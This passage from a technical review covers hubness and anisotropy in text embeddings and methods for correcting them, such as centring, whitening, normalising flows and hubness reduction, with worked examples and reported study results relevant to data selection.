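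A drawback of renormalisation is that it gives B's tiny residual as much weight as A's large one. If B had landed at (10, 0.2, 0) by chance, it would score 1 after centring and renormalisation, again above A. Which ranking is better therefore depends on whether a small residual holds real content or mostly noise. Small residuals can come from bland wording or from long texts, since averaging over more tokens cancels more of their variation.

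A study by Parupudi suggests that real encoders distort as well as compress. It compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Where an encoder's variance was spread evenly, no measure improved on cosine by a useful margin. Where a few directions held most of the variance, measures based on coordinate ranks or sums of absolute differences scored about 20 percent higher than cosine on average. The absolute gain was modest because cosine scored low on those encoders. Both kinds of measure limit the influence of a few very large coordinates, which no increasing function of the cosine can do.

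### Why central points become hubs

In the approximation above, a small residual raises a candidate's score for every query, so the same candidate can appear in many neighbour lists. The $k$-occurrence of a point $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. A hub is a point with an unusually high $k$-occurrence.

Every point has $k$ neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ over a collection is always exactly $k$, and only the shape of the distribution can reveal hubs. The usual measure is its skewness,

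$$S_{N_k}=\frac{E\left[(N_k-k)^3\right]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $N_k$. Take ten points and $k=1$. If two points have a count of 2, six have 1 and two have 0, the skewness is 0. If one point has a count of 5, five have 1 and four have 0, it is 2.1.

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others, are a normal feature of high-dimensional data. The researchers drew 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates, found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and counted how often each point appeared as a neighbour. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 100 dimensions, some points were neighbours of hundreds of others. These were mostly points near the mean. The rank correlation between a point's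 count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

Expanding the squared distance between a query $x$ and a candidate $z$, both measured from the mean, gives a reason:

$$\|x-z\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|z\|^2-2\,x\cdot z.$$

The first term is the same for all candidates. The second depends only on the candidate and favours central ones. Only the third depends on both the query and the candidate, and it averages to zero over all queries. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto, 2018) uses this to measure the advantage of central points. If two candidates' squared norms differ by $\gamma$ standard deviations, their expected squared distances from a query differ by $\gamma s^2\sqrt{2d}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of each coordinate and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

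This advantage grows with $\sqrt d$, but so does the typical size of $x\cdot z$. In normally distributed data, the candidate's norm accounts for about a third of the variation in squared distance from a typical query, whatever the number of dimensions. The growth alone therefore can't explain why hubs appear only in high dimensions.

The other part of the explanation is that high-dimensional points have no close neighbours. Among 10,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 3 dimensions, a typical point is 1.6 from the mean and has a neighbour about 0.1 away, so a point near the mean would not be nearer. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is 10 from the mean, but its nearest neighbour is about 11 away, so a point exactly at the mean would be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. No sampled point lies there, but the points closest to the mean appear in a large share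 of the neighbour lists.

Since the counts add up to $k$ times the number of points, high counts for some points mean low counts for others. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) calls a point that appears in no neighbour list an antihub. Antihubs usually lie far from the centre. A data selection method that only considers the nearest neighbours of its targets can never choose a text that is in none of their lists, even if the text closely matches a target in content.

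The pattern also occurs in search. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) counted how often written queries retrieved each video in a collection. A few videos came up very often in four models on one benchmark, and in one of those models on four other datasets. On the first benchmark, some videos never came up.

Real collections have clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. In most of the 50 real datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, $k$-occurrence was more strongly related to a point's distance from the nearest cluster centre than to its distance from the overall mean. For 2,000 film reviews represented by word counts and compared by cosine, $k$-occurrence had a skewness of 8.8, and its correlation was −0.74 with distance from the nearest cluster centre and −0.60 with distance from the overall mean. A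 hub may therefore be typical of film reviews or of news reports rather than of the whole collection, and subtracting a single overall mean may leave such hubs in place.

Radovanović and colleagues also state that hubs do not occur when a rule links each point to all others within a fixed distance instead of to its $k$ nearest neighbours. That is true of evenly spread points, but in normally distributed data a central point has more points within any given distance than an outlying one. A fixed cut-off therefore does not remove the advantage of central points.

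### Hubness without anisotropy

Hubness and anisotropy often occur together, but each can occur without the other. The same experiments included points drawn uniformly from a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1, so their mean is far from the origin. The average cosines in the table follow from the two distributions, and the skewness is based on each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

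| Points | Dimensions | Average cosine | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 3 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Cube | 100 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| Normal, centred on the origin | 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Normal, centred on the origin | 100 | 0 | 19.2 |

The three-dimensional cube has a large offset but almost no hubs, whether distance is Euclidean or cosine. The 100-dimensional normal data have the strongest hubs in the table, even though they are isotropic by both definitions, with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The average cosine therefore can't be used to test whether data have hubs.

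Radovanović and colleagues found that the hubs in the normal data disappeared under cosine distance, while the high-dimensional cube still had hubs. The earlier approximation suggests why. Cosine divides out each candidate's distance from the centre when the mean is zero, but with a large offset it behaves more like Euclidean distance between residuals, and central candidates regain their advantage. An offset can therefore produce hubs in normalised text embeddings with many dimensions.

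Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, prove that points spread uniformly over a sphere have zero mean and the same density everywhere, so no location is more likely than another to produce hubs. They also warn that a perfectly uniform arrangement would destroy the grouping of similar items, which is the reason for using embeddings.

An elongated spread may reduce hubness. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values of each coordinate across the points in a dataset, which keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks the links between coordinates. The skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional datasets, from 0.8 to 5.5 in one with 216 coordinates. Hubness thus depends on how many directions the data effectively vary in. Embeddings with most of their variance in a few directions should have fewer hubs than evenly spread ones, although those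 few directions may matter little for content.

Radovanović and colleagues place hubs in regions of low density, while Trosten and colleagues cite work that places them in regions of high density. Both are right for normally distributed data. Hubs lie near the mean, where the number of points per unit of volume is highest, but in high dimensions the region around the mean has so little volume that hardly any points fall in it.

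### Hubs that reflect real frequency

A high $k$-occurrence is not always an error. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 excerpts of 20 words from each of three text collections and treated the ten most probable next tokens as each excerpt's nearest neighbours.

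The skewness was above 40 for every model and collection, and every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists. The hubs were tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their $k$-occurrence increased with their frequency in the collection, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63. It also depended on the type of text. For Pythia on a mixed collection called Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from that collection but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books.

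When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k excerpt was a hub, it was correct 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens. A method that suppressed all hubs would therefore remove many correct predictions. Common words may be easier to predict, so the higher accuracy does not show that the model gives them the right probability.

In a test much closer to data selection, Nielsen and colleagues then compared excerpts with one another, using the last token's vector from the final layer. The distributions were again highly skewed, but now the hubs appeared as neighbours of excerpts with unrelated meanings. The researchers judged this by reading examples and did not measure an error rate. Every excerpt had 20 words, so differences in length are an unlikely cause. The excerpts broke off at arbitrary points, which may make the last token's vector a poor summary of the whole.

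Comparing tokens' output embeddings gave similar results. The hubs included long strings of spaces, padding markers and stray word fragments, and their $k$-occurrence did not follow token frequency. Whether a hub is useful therefore depends on the comparison. A text that is close to many targets may be relevant to all of them, so a high $k$-occurrence alone is not a reason to discard it.

### Density estimates and anomaly detection

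Some methods look at how crowded the space around a text is, rather than at which texts are nearest. If $R_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, a ball of that radius holds $k$ of the $n$ texts. Dividing their share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the local density,

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A small $R_k$ means a high density, which users may take as a sign that the content is common.

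That reading assumes that the encoder uses the same scale everywhere. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts on each of two topics, equally varied in content, but the encoder places the texts on the second topic half as far apart. Their $R_k$ is then half as large, so in ten dimensions their estimated density is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as high, even though both topics are equally common. This could happen if the encoder averages independent token vectors and the texts on the second topic are four times as long, because the spread of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vectors averaged.

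The exponent makes the estimate extremely sensitive. In 768 dimensions, reducing $R_k$ by 1 percent multiplies the estimated density by about 2,000. A common alternative is to use $R_k$ itself as an outlier score, with a large distance marking an unusual text. This avoids the exponent but still depends on the local scale, as in this invented example:

| Text | Distance to the $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|
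| Unusual short text | 1.5 |
| Ordinary short text | 1.0 |
| Unusual long text | 0.75 |
| Ordinary long text | 0.5 |

Within each length, the unusual text has the higher score. But a cut-off of 0.9 for the whole collection flags both short texts and neither long one. A rule that thins out dense regions to increase variety would remove mainly long texts, however varied they were.

Text anomaly detection, which looks for texts unlike those in a training set, uses such distances directly. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), simple nearest-neighbour detectors performed as well as deep-learning methods on language-model embeddings. The geometry of the embeddings can therefore matter even when a more complex detector is available.

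Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, mainly on classification tasks from the MTEB benchmark converted into anomaly detection tasks. They found that encoders trained for similarity suit the task well, and attributed this both to what the encoders learn about meaning and to a geometry that fits the detectors better. A simple transformation of the finished embeddings also significantly improved detection.

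Comparing encoders can't separate the effect of geometry from that of meaning, because similarity training changes both. The transformation is better evidence that geometry matters, since it leaves the encoder and its training unchanged. But it does not show that length was the cause, because such a transformation can also correct an offset or an uneven spread unrelated to length.

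## Methods for correcting the geometry

Most corrections transform the embeddings an encoder produces and leave the encoder unchanged. Fitting the transformation requires a sample of texts but no labels, and an unsuitable sample can make the embeddings worse than they were before the correction. Other methods adjust the distances between neighbours or train the encoder differently.

### Centring

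Centring subtracts the mean of a corpus from every embedding:

$$\tilde x=x-\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i .$$

This removes the offset but not an elongated spread, and it changes Euclidean distances only if renormalisation follows.

A few thousand texts are enough to estimate a mean, but subtracting a single mean may not centre every group in the pool. Suppose 90 percent of a pool consists of short chat messages with mean $m_1$, and 10 percent consists of long documents with mean $m_2$. After centring, the messages average $0.1(m_1-m_2)$ and the documents average $-0.9(m_1-m_2)$. The documents' offset is nine times as large as the messages', so the documents can still have high cosines with one another.

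Targeted selection needs to subtract the same $\mu$ from the targets and the candidates. Centring a set of medical questions on their own mean removes what the questions have in common, which is what the search was meant to match.

### Removing leading components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, centre the vectors, find their principal components $u_1,u_2,\dots$, and delete the first $D$ of them:

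$$x'=\tilde x-\sum_{i=1}^{D}(u_i\cdot\tilde x)\,u_i .$$

The formula in the paper has $x$ in place of $\tilde x$ inside the sum. Applied as printed, the formula would leave a new offset along the deleted directions.

This method discards the strongest directions, whereas dimension reduction usually discards the weakest. Mu and Viswanath justify it by showing that the leading components of word vectors such as GloVe and Word2Vec largely encode word frequency. They suggest setting $D$, the number of directions removed, to about $d/100$, which would be 8 for 768 dimensions.

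They tested the method on sentence similarity by averaging the word vectors of each sentence. The correlation with human ratings rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for Word2Vec, which was already much more isotropic. On one small set of word pairs, however, the method lowered GloVe's score from 77.0 to 74.4.

A leading component can also carry content. In the earlier example of two round clusters with centres at 20 and −20 on one axis, the first component is that axis, and deleting it merges the clusters. If the clusters were program code and ordinary prose, a search for code would then return prose. Mu and Viswanath raise a related concern about an earlier method that removes the leading direction of a dataset's own sentences. In a collection of headlines, that direction may encode what is common to news articles. They avoid this problem by computing the components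 over a whole vocabulary, but text embeddings have no equivalent of a vocabulary, so their users have to choose a corpus.

### Standardising or zeroing dominant dimensions

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

After standardisation, a coordinate with a huge mean or variance counts no more than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel report that cosines between standardised vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, and that the apparent loss of quality in later layers disappeared.

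Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so it misses elongation in directions other than the coordinate axes. If two coordinates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.98, the cloud is about ten times as long as it is wide, and standardisation doesn't change that. Standardisation also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, whether or not that variation is meaningful.

A simpler option is to set the dominant dimensions to zero. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) tried this on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. The task was to find a sentence's translation by cosine similarity, with English paired with 36 other languages. In the layer they used, random sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and a single dimension contributed 0.77 of that.

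Zeroing this coordinate raised accuracy only from 50.4 to 53.0 percent. Its large contribution must have been similar for most candidates, so it raised the cosines much more than it changed their order. Zeroing 18 large coordinates raised accuracy to 60.1 percent. But Hämmerl and colleagues used the test data to choose the 18, which they note a working system could not do.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the offset and the whole of the elongation. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a set of embeddings, written as row vectors. They then decompose the covariance into principal directions and variances:

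$$\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top,\qquad W=U\Lambda^{-1/2},\qquad \tilde x=(x-\mu)W .$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. Multiplying by $W$ expresses each residual in these directions and divides each component by its standard deviation. To reduce the number of dimensions to $k$, Su and colleagues keep only the first $k$ columns of $W$.

Take four texts in two dimensions, with mean $(20, 10)$:

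| Text | Embedding | Residual | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (27.4, 16.8) | (7.4, 6.8) | (1, 1) |
| B | (28.6, 15.2) | (8.6, 5.2) | (1, −1) |
| C | (11.4, 4.8) | (−8.6, −5.2) | (−1, 1) |
| D | (12.6, 3.2) | (−7.4, −6.8) | (−1, −1) |

The covariance matrix and the resulting transformation are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}64.36&47.52\\47.52&36.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&-0.6\\0.06&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

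The variance is 100 along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and 1 along $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so $W$ divides the component along the first direction by 10 and leaves the component along the second unchanged. For A, this gives $7.4\times0.08+6.8\times0.06=1$ and $-7.4\times0.6+6.8\times0.8=1$.

The cosine between A and B is 0.998 for the raw embeddings, 0.98 after centring and 0 after whitening. The corresponding cosines between A and C are 0.99, −0.98 and 0. In the original space, A and B are 2 apart and A and C are 20 apart, but whitening makes the two distances equal.

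Whitening helps if the minor direction carries content, but it amplifies any noise there. If a slight rewording moves A by 1.5 along the minor direction, the cosine between the two versions is 0.99 after centring alone but 0.32 after whitening.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Suppose 50 of 768 directions each carry content with variance 100, and noise adds a variance of 1 in every direction. Noise then makes up 13 percent of the total variance before whitening and 94 percent afterwards, because whitening gives the 718 directions of pure noise the same weight as the 50 useful ones. Keeping only the 50 useful directions ($k = 50$) reduces the share of noise to 1 percent. The choice of $k$ can therefore matter more than the whitening, although real embeddings rarely have such a clear boundary between content and noise.

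Su and colleagues tested whitening on seven sentence-similarity benchmarks. They fitted it either on sentences from a general corpus for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, or on each benchmark's own sentences, without their labels. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings across the seven benchmarks, and includes normalising flows, a more flexible method, for comparison.

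| Correction | Fitted on | BERT | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.7 | 75.0 |
| Whitening, all 768 dimensions | NLI corpus | 67.6 | 76.8 |
| Whitening, all 768 dimensions | Benchmark sentences | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| Whitening, 256 dimensions | NLI corpus | 67.7 | 77.1 |
| Whitening, 256 dimensions | Benchmark sentences | 69.9 | 77.7 |
| Normalising flow | NLI corpus | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| Normalising flow | Benchmark sentences | 69.6 | 77.4 |

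Whitening helped BERT most on average when Su and colleagues fitted it on the sentences being compared, but on one benchmark, SICK-R, this lowered the score from 63.8 to 60.6. Whitening can be fitted the same way in data selection, because the whole pool is available. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* applies whitening to instruction data.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found a much larger failure. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from eight models, with and without whitening. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy dropped from 79.5 to 76.3 percent for BERT, from 84.5 to 77.3 for OpenAI's embeddings and from 81.5 to 66.2 for LLaMA. Whitening also raised the IsoScore of LLaMA2's embeddings from near 0 to near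 1, so embeddings can become more isotropic and still be much worse for classification.

A linear classifier could in principle undo whitening, because whitening in all dimensions is reversible. With limited training data, however, the useful directions are harder to find once all directions have the same variance.

Small samples probably also explain part of the fall. A set of $N$ embeddings varies along at most $N-1$ directions. If $N$ is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening along all $N-1$ directions gives every pair of texts the same cosine, $-1/(N-1)$, which erases all information about similarity. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. Whitening lowered its scores by about 30 points on datasets with 3,777 and 5,956 texts, but by only 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,500. A paraphrase dataset with 1,513 samples does not fit this pattern, since LLaMA's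 score fell by only 5 points there, from a lower starting point.

A few hundred target examples are a very bad sample for estimating the mean and covariance used in whitening. The pool is usually large enough, and a program can update both as it reads the embeddings, without keeping them all in memory.

### Normalising flows

A whitening matrix stretches all parts of the space in the same way. A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that can bend the space as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, train one to turn BERT's embeddings into a standard normal distribution, without changing BERT. For an embedding $u$ and a flow $f$, they maximise the average of

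$$\log p\left(f^{-1}(u)\right)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(u)}{\partial u}\right|,$$

where $p$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term is highest when every embedding maps to the origin. The second term prevents this by rewarding transformations that expand the space. If $f$ can only shift and multiply by a matrix, the best solution is whitening.

Li and colleagues wanted to correct uneven density as well as anisotropy. In BERT's table of word vectors, the average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group they examined. They argue that rare words leave sparse regions where embeddings have no clear meaning.

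This version of the flow can't even out density. For simplicity, the network uses only additions, reorderings and fixed rescalings, which together change volume by the same factor everywhere. A region that is ten times as dense as another therefore stays ten times as dense, although the flow can move it closer to the origin.

In the table above, flows did no better than whitening with 256 dimensions. They take longer to fit and give less reliable results. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) collects criticisms from other papers, including one that found the flow worse than plain averaged BERT vectors under Euclidean distance. *Kernel-Whitening* (2022) adds that flows struggle with tiny datasets. It also points out that whitening removes only linear correlations, which is the main reason to consider a flow.

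### Cluster-wise correction

When a space consists of separate clusters, its overall principal components may not match the directions that dominate within each cluster. Rajaee and Pilehvar therefore cluster token vectors with k-means, then subtract each cluster's mean and remove its leading components. They then average the corrected token vectors of each sentence. The table gives average correlations with human ratings over seven sentence-similarity benchmarks.

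| Model | No correction | Components of the whole space removed | Components of each cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Removing components from the whole space produced most of the gain, and removing them separately within each cluster added about two points. Rajaee and Pilehvar tuned both methods on a development set from one of the benchmarks. The best number of components to remove from the whole space was between 15 and 30, two to four times the number given by the $d/100$ rule.

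Their analysis also found that the removed directions encoded sentence structure for punctuation and words such as "the", and tense for verbs. Before the correction, BERT's embeddings of a verb were on average 14.24 apart when the uses had the same tense but different meanings, and 14.87 apart when they had the same meaning but different tenses. Afterwards, the distances were 10.50 and 10.32, so uses with the same meaning were slightly closer together than uses with the same tense.

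For whole-text embeddings, clusters may correspond to topics, in which case subtracting a cluster's mean removes the topic. A legal text and a recipe with the same residual after subtraction would have a cosine similarity of 1. Two near-copies on opposite sides of a cluster boundary have different means subtracted and can end up far apart, which would make duplicates harder to find.

Removing the cluster means can also be useful. When Hämmerl and colleagues applied the method to XLM-R's sentence embeddings, accuracy at finding translations rose from 50.4 to 69.0 percent. Their plots show that XLM-R places Arabic and Bengali sentences almost entirely apart from English ones. The clusters probably corresponded partly to languages, which are irrelevant when matching translations.

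### Correcting neighbour lists

Hubness reduction leaves the embeddings alone and rescales the distances between them. Local scaling compares each distance with what is normal for the two texts involved:

$$\ell=1-e^{-t},\qquad t=\frac{d}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{d}{\sigma_y}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between texts $x$ and $y$, $\ell$ is the scaled distance, and $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose a short query with $\sigma=1$ has two candidates. One is a long text at distance 0.8, in a crowded region where $\sigma=0.5$. The other is a short text at distance 0.9, with $\sigma=1$.

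| Candidate | Distance | Exponent | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 0.8 | −0.64/0.5 = −1.28 | 0.72 |
| Short text | 0.9 | −0.81/1 = −0.81 | 0.56 |

The short text is now nearer. Because $\sigma_x$ is the same for all of a query's candidates, only the candidates' own scales can change their order.

Mutual proximity is the probability that two texts are both closer to each other than to a randomly chosen third text. A hub is close to most texts, so even a text a small distance from it can have a low mutual proximity to it. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) applies a similar idea to cosines. Its score is $2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$, where $r$ is a text's average cosine with its nearest neighbours.

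These methods depend on the collection as a whole. If a pool contains more than $m$ copies of the same text, that text's $\sigma$ is zero and local scaling fails. Even a few near-copies can make a text's $\sigma$ so small that it no longer counts as close to any target. Removing duplicates first is therefore safer. Hubness reduction can also demote a text that is relevant to many targets. According to Feldbauer and colleagues, the exact methods take quadratic time in the number of texts, but approximate versions take linear time.

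Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested mutual proximity on text embeddings. They combined it with f-norm, which replaces the values of each coordinate with draws from a standard normal distribution in the same rank order, then renormalises each embedding. To test the methods, they classified texts by the labels of their nearest neighbours. The table averages results for four widely used encoders on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts. The last column is the share of places in neighbour lists that would have to change for every text to appear equally often.

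| Correction | Classification errors | Skewness of $k$-occurrence | Places to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 9.3 | 0.37 |
| f-norm | 31.2% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Mutual proximity | 28.9% | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| Both | 28.9% | 2.0 | 0.30 |

Mutual proximity accounts for all the improvement in accuracy, even though it made the skewness worse. It left a few extreme hubs in place, which were posts that were empty or contained only spaces. F-norm removed those hubs but barely changed the errors. Skewness can thus be a misleading measure of success, because a few worthless texts can dominate it. Deleting empty texts before looking for hubs also helps.

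On news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers, the initial skewness was only about 2, and the corrections hardly changed the errors. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 encoders with different base models and training settings. The combined correction reduced errors whenever the initial skewness was above 3, which they suggest as a rule of thumb for when to apply it.

### Contrastive training

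Contrastive training can prevent an uneven geometry from forming in the first place. For a matching pair with similarity $s^+$ and many mismatched pairs with similarity $s$, the loss is approximately

$$-\frac{s^+}{\tau}+\log E\left[e^{s/\tau}\right]$$

plus a constant. When the similarities are small relative to $\tau$, the second term is close to

$$\frac{E[s]}{\tau}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{2\tau^2}.$$

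For unit vectors, $E[s]$ is the squared norm of the mean embedding, so the first part penalises an offset. When the mean is zero, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is $1/k$, where $k$ is the participation ratio, so the second part penalises elongation. Wang and Isola showed in 2020 that an even spread over the sphere minimises the whole term when there are very many mismatched pairs. They call this even spread "uniformity" and the closeness of matching pairs "alignment".

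SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) spreads embeddings more evenly without labelled pairs. It encodes each sentence twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, then treats the two results as a match and the other sentences in the batch as mismatches. Some methods for images get an even spread by whitening during training instead of pushing mismatched pairs apart. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) combines whitening with contrastive training for text.

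The loss pushes embeddings apart less strongly once matching pairs score clearly higher than mismatched ones. With a $\tau$ of 0.01, if a mismatched pair's cosine is 0.1 lower than the matching pair's, its term in the loss is only 0.00005 times as large. Training can therefore end while the average cosine is still high, which may be why E5 gives high cosines to loosely related sentences.

An encoder whose embeddings are already spread out should gain little from a later correction. Hämmerl and colleagues compared XLM-R and multilingual BERT with a multilingual Sentence-BERT initialized from XLM-R. The table shows their accuracy at finding translations.

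| Model | Average cosine before correction | No correction | Cluster-wise | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.73 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 87.4% |

Both corrections brought the average cosine of all three models almost to 0, but XLM-R still did much worse than the uncorrected Sentence-BERT. Both corrections improved XLM-R and made Sentence-BERT worse on each of four sets of sentence pairs rated for similarity across languages. Each set has only 250 pairs, and so fewer sentences than the embeddings have dimensions. Poorly fitted corrections may therefore explain some of the harm to Sentence-BERT.

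This evidence is indirect, because that Sentence-BERT was trained on translated sentences, which taught it to match translations as well as changing its geometry. Other results are consistent with it, though. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA but not for encoders trained on similarity, including SimCSE. Hämmerl and colleagues also cite another paper by Rajaee and Pilehvar, *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), in which removing leading components helped the original model but harmed Sentence-BERT.

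Su and colleagues gained up to 2.7 points by whitening Sentence-BERT. Their version of the model was trained to classify sentence pairs, not to push mismatched pairs apart, which may have left more for whitening to correct.

Contrastive training doesn't reliably remove hubs either. The four encoders that Nielsen and Hansen corrected had all been trained extensively on similarity, yet they produced strong hubs on 20 Newsgroups. They produced far fewer on Yahoo Answers, which was part of their training data. So a correction may still be worthwhile when the pool differs from the encoder's training texts.

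### Matching corrections to problems

The geometric corrections all apply the same rule to a text of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, so they affect length bias only indirectly, through the offset, the spread or the local density. TempScale addresses length directly by sharpening attention inside the encoder, but its gains were small.

In the averaging model from earlier, with $r=20$ and $q=0.4$, subtracting the true mean brings the expected cosine of unrelated texts to 0 at every length. But among texts on the same topic as a 10-token target, the expected cosine with the target is 0.17 for a 10-token text and 0.40 for a 1,000-token text, so a targeted selection would still favour long texts among the relevant ones.

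| Correction | Offset | Elongation | Hubs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring and renormalising | Removes it | No effect | Reduces those due to an offset | Removes only the effect of the shared mean |
| Removing leading components | Removes it | Reduces it | Indirect | Only if a removed component follows length |
| Standardising coordinates | Removes it | Only along the coordinate axes | Indirect | Indirect |
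| Zeroing dominant dimensions | Reduces it | Only along the coordinate axes | Indirect | Indirect |
| Whitening | Removes it | Removes it | Indirect | Indirect |
| Normalising flow | Removes it if the fit is good | Removes it if the fit is good | Indirect | Indirect |
| Cluster-wise correction | Removes it in each cluster | Reduces it in each cluster | May reduce those at cluster centres | Only if clusters follow length |
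| Local scaling, mutual proximity, CSLS | No effect on embeddings | No effect on embeddings | Reduces them | Only through local density |
| Contrastive training | Usually reduces it | Usually reduces it | Less reliable on unfamiliar texts | Can weaken or strengthen it |

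## When anisotropy does harm and when it does not

The argument that anisotropy is a defect is that unrelated texts have high similarities, so similarity carries less information, tasks that use the embeddings suffer, and making the embeddings more isotropic should help. Many measurements support the first claim, but the later ones don't follow automatically, and experiments on them seem to give conflicting results. The results conflict partly because an offset and an elongated spread have different effects, and partly because some experiments compare embeddings directly while others train a model to use them.

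### High similarities and lost information

An offset can raise all cosines without changing their order. In an extreme example, Wagh and Singh used models without similarity training to compute cosines for 1,500 sentence pairs, then compared the cosines with human ratings.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, average of tokens | 0.984 | 0.65 |
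| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 0.53 |
| Mamba, outputs read every 32 tokens | 0.9999 | 0.32 |
| Mamba, final raw state | 0.9992 | 0.28 |
| Mamba, average of outputs | 0.9966 | 0.24 |

The Mamba vectors with the highest average cosine agreed best with people's judgments. Wagh and Singh conclude that the Mamba correlations reflect noise, but with 1,500 pairs, chance alone would typically give a correlation of only about 0.03. Even cosines this close together can partly reflect meaning.

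Such a narrow range does create a rounding problem. In a separate sample of Mamba's raw states, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.000044. The common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.0005 just below 1, so storing these cosines in 16 bits would round most of them to the same value.

Cosine similarity loses more information when a few coordinates vary enormously, as in the late layers that Timkey and van Schijndel examined. Those coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. The model's predictions also drew on the other coordinates, so the embedding still contained the information that cosine similarity missed.

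Gao, Xu and colleagues found that anisotropy harms search mainly when it comes from mixing varied content in one text.

### Unused dimensions

A related complaint is that anisotropic embeddings waste dimensions. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) deleted coordinates from the embeddings of six contrastively trained encoders and tested them on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. After losing a random half of their coordinates, the embeddings kept about 95 percent of their classification performance and 90 percent of their retrieval performance. E5-Mistral kept 90 percent of its performance even after losing the last 90 percent of its coordinates.

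If anisotropy explained this, more isotropic embeddings should lose more performance when they are cut in half. To test that, Takeshita and colleagues trained BERT and T5 contrastively and saved checkpoints during training. T5's embeddings became more isotropic and its retrieval scores rose, but the share of performance it kept after its embeddings were halved stayed nearly constant.

They suggest that random deletion does little damage because it removes harmful coordinates as well as useful ones. Of the 768 coordinates in one encoder, MPNet, 595 raised retrieval scores when deleted individually. The gains were tiny, though, and some may be due to chance.

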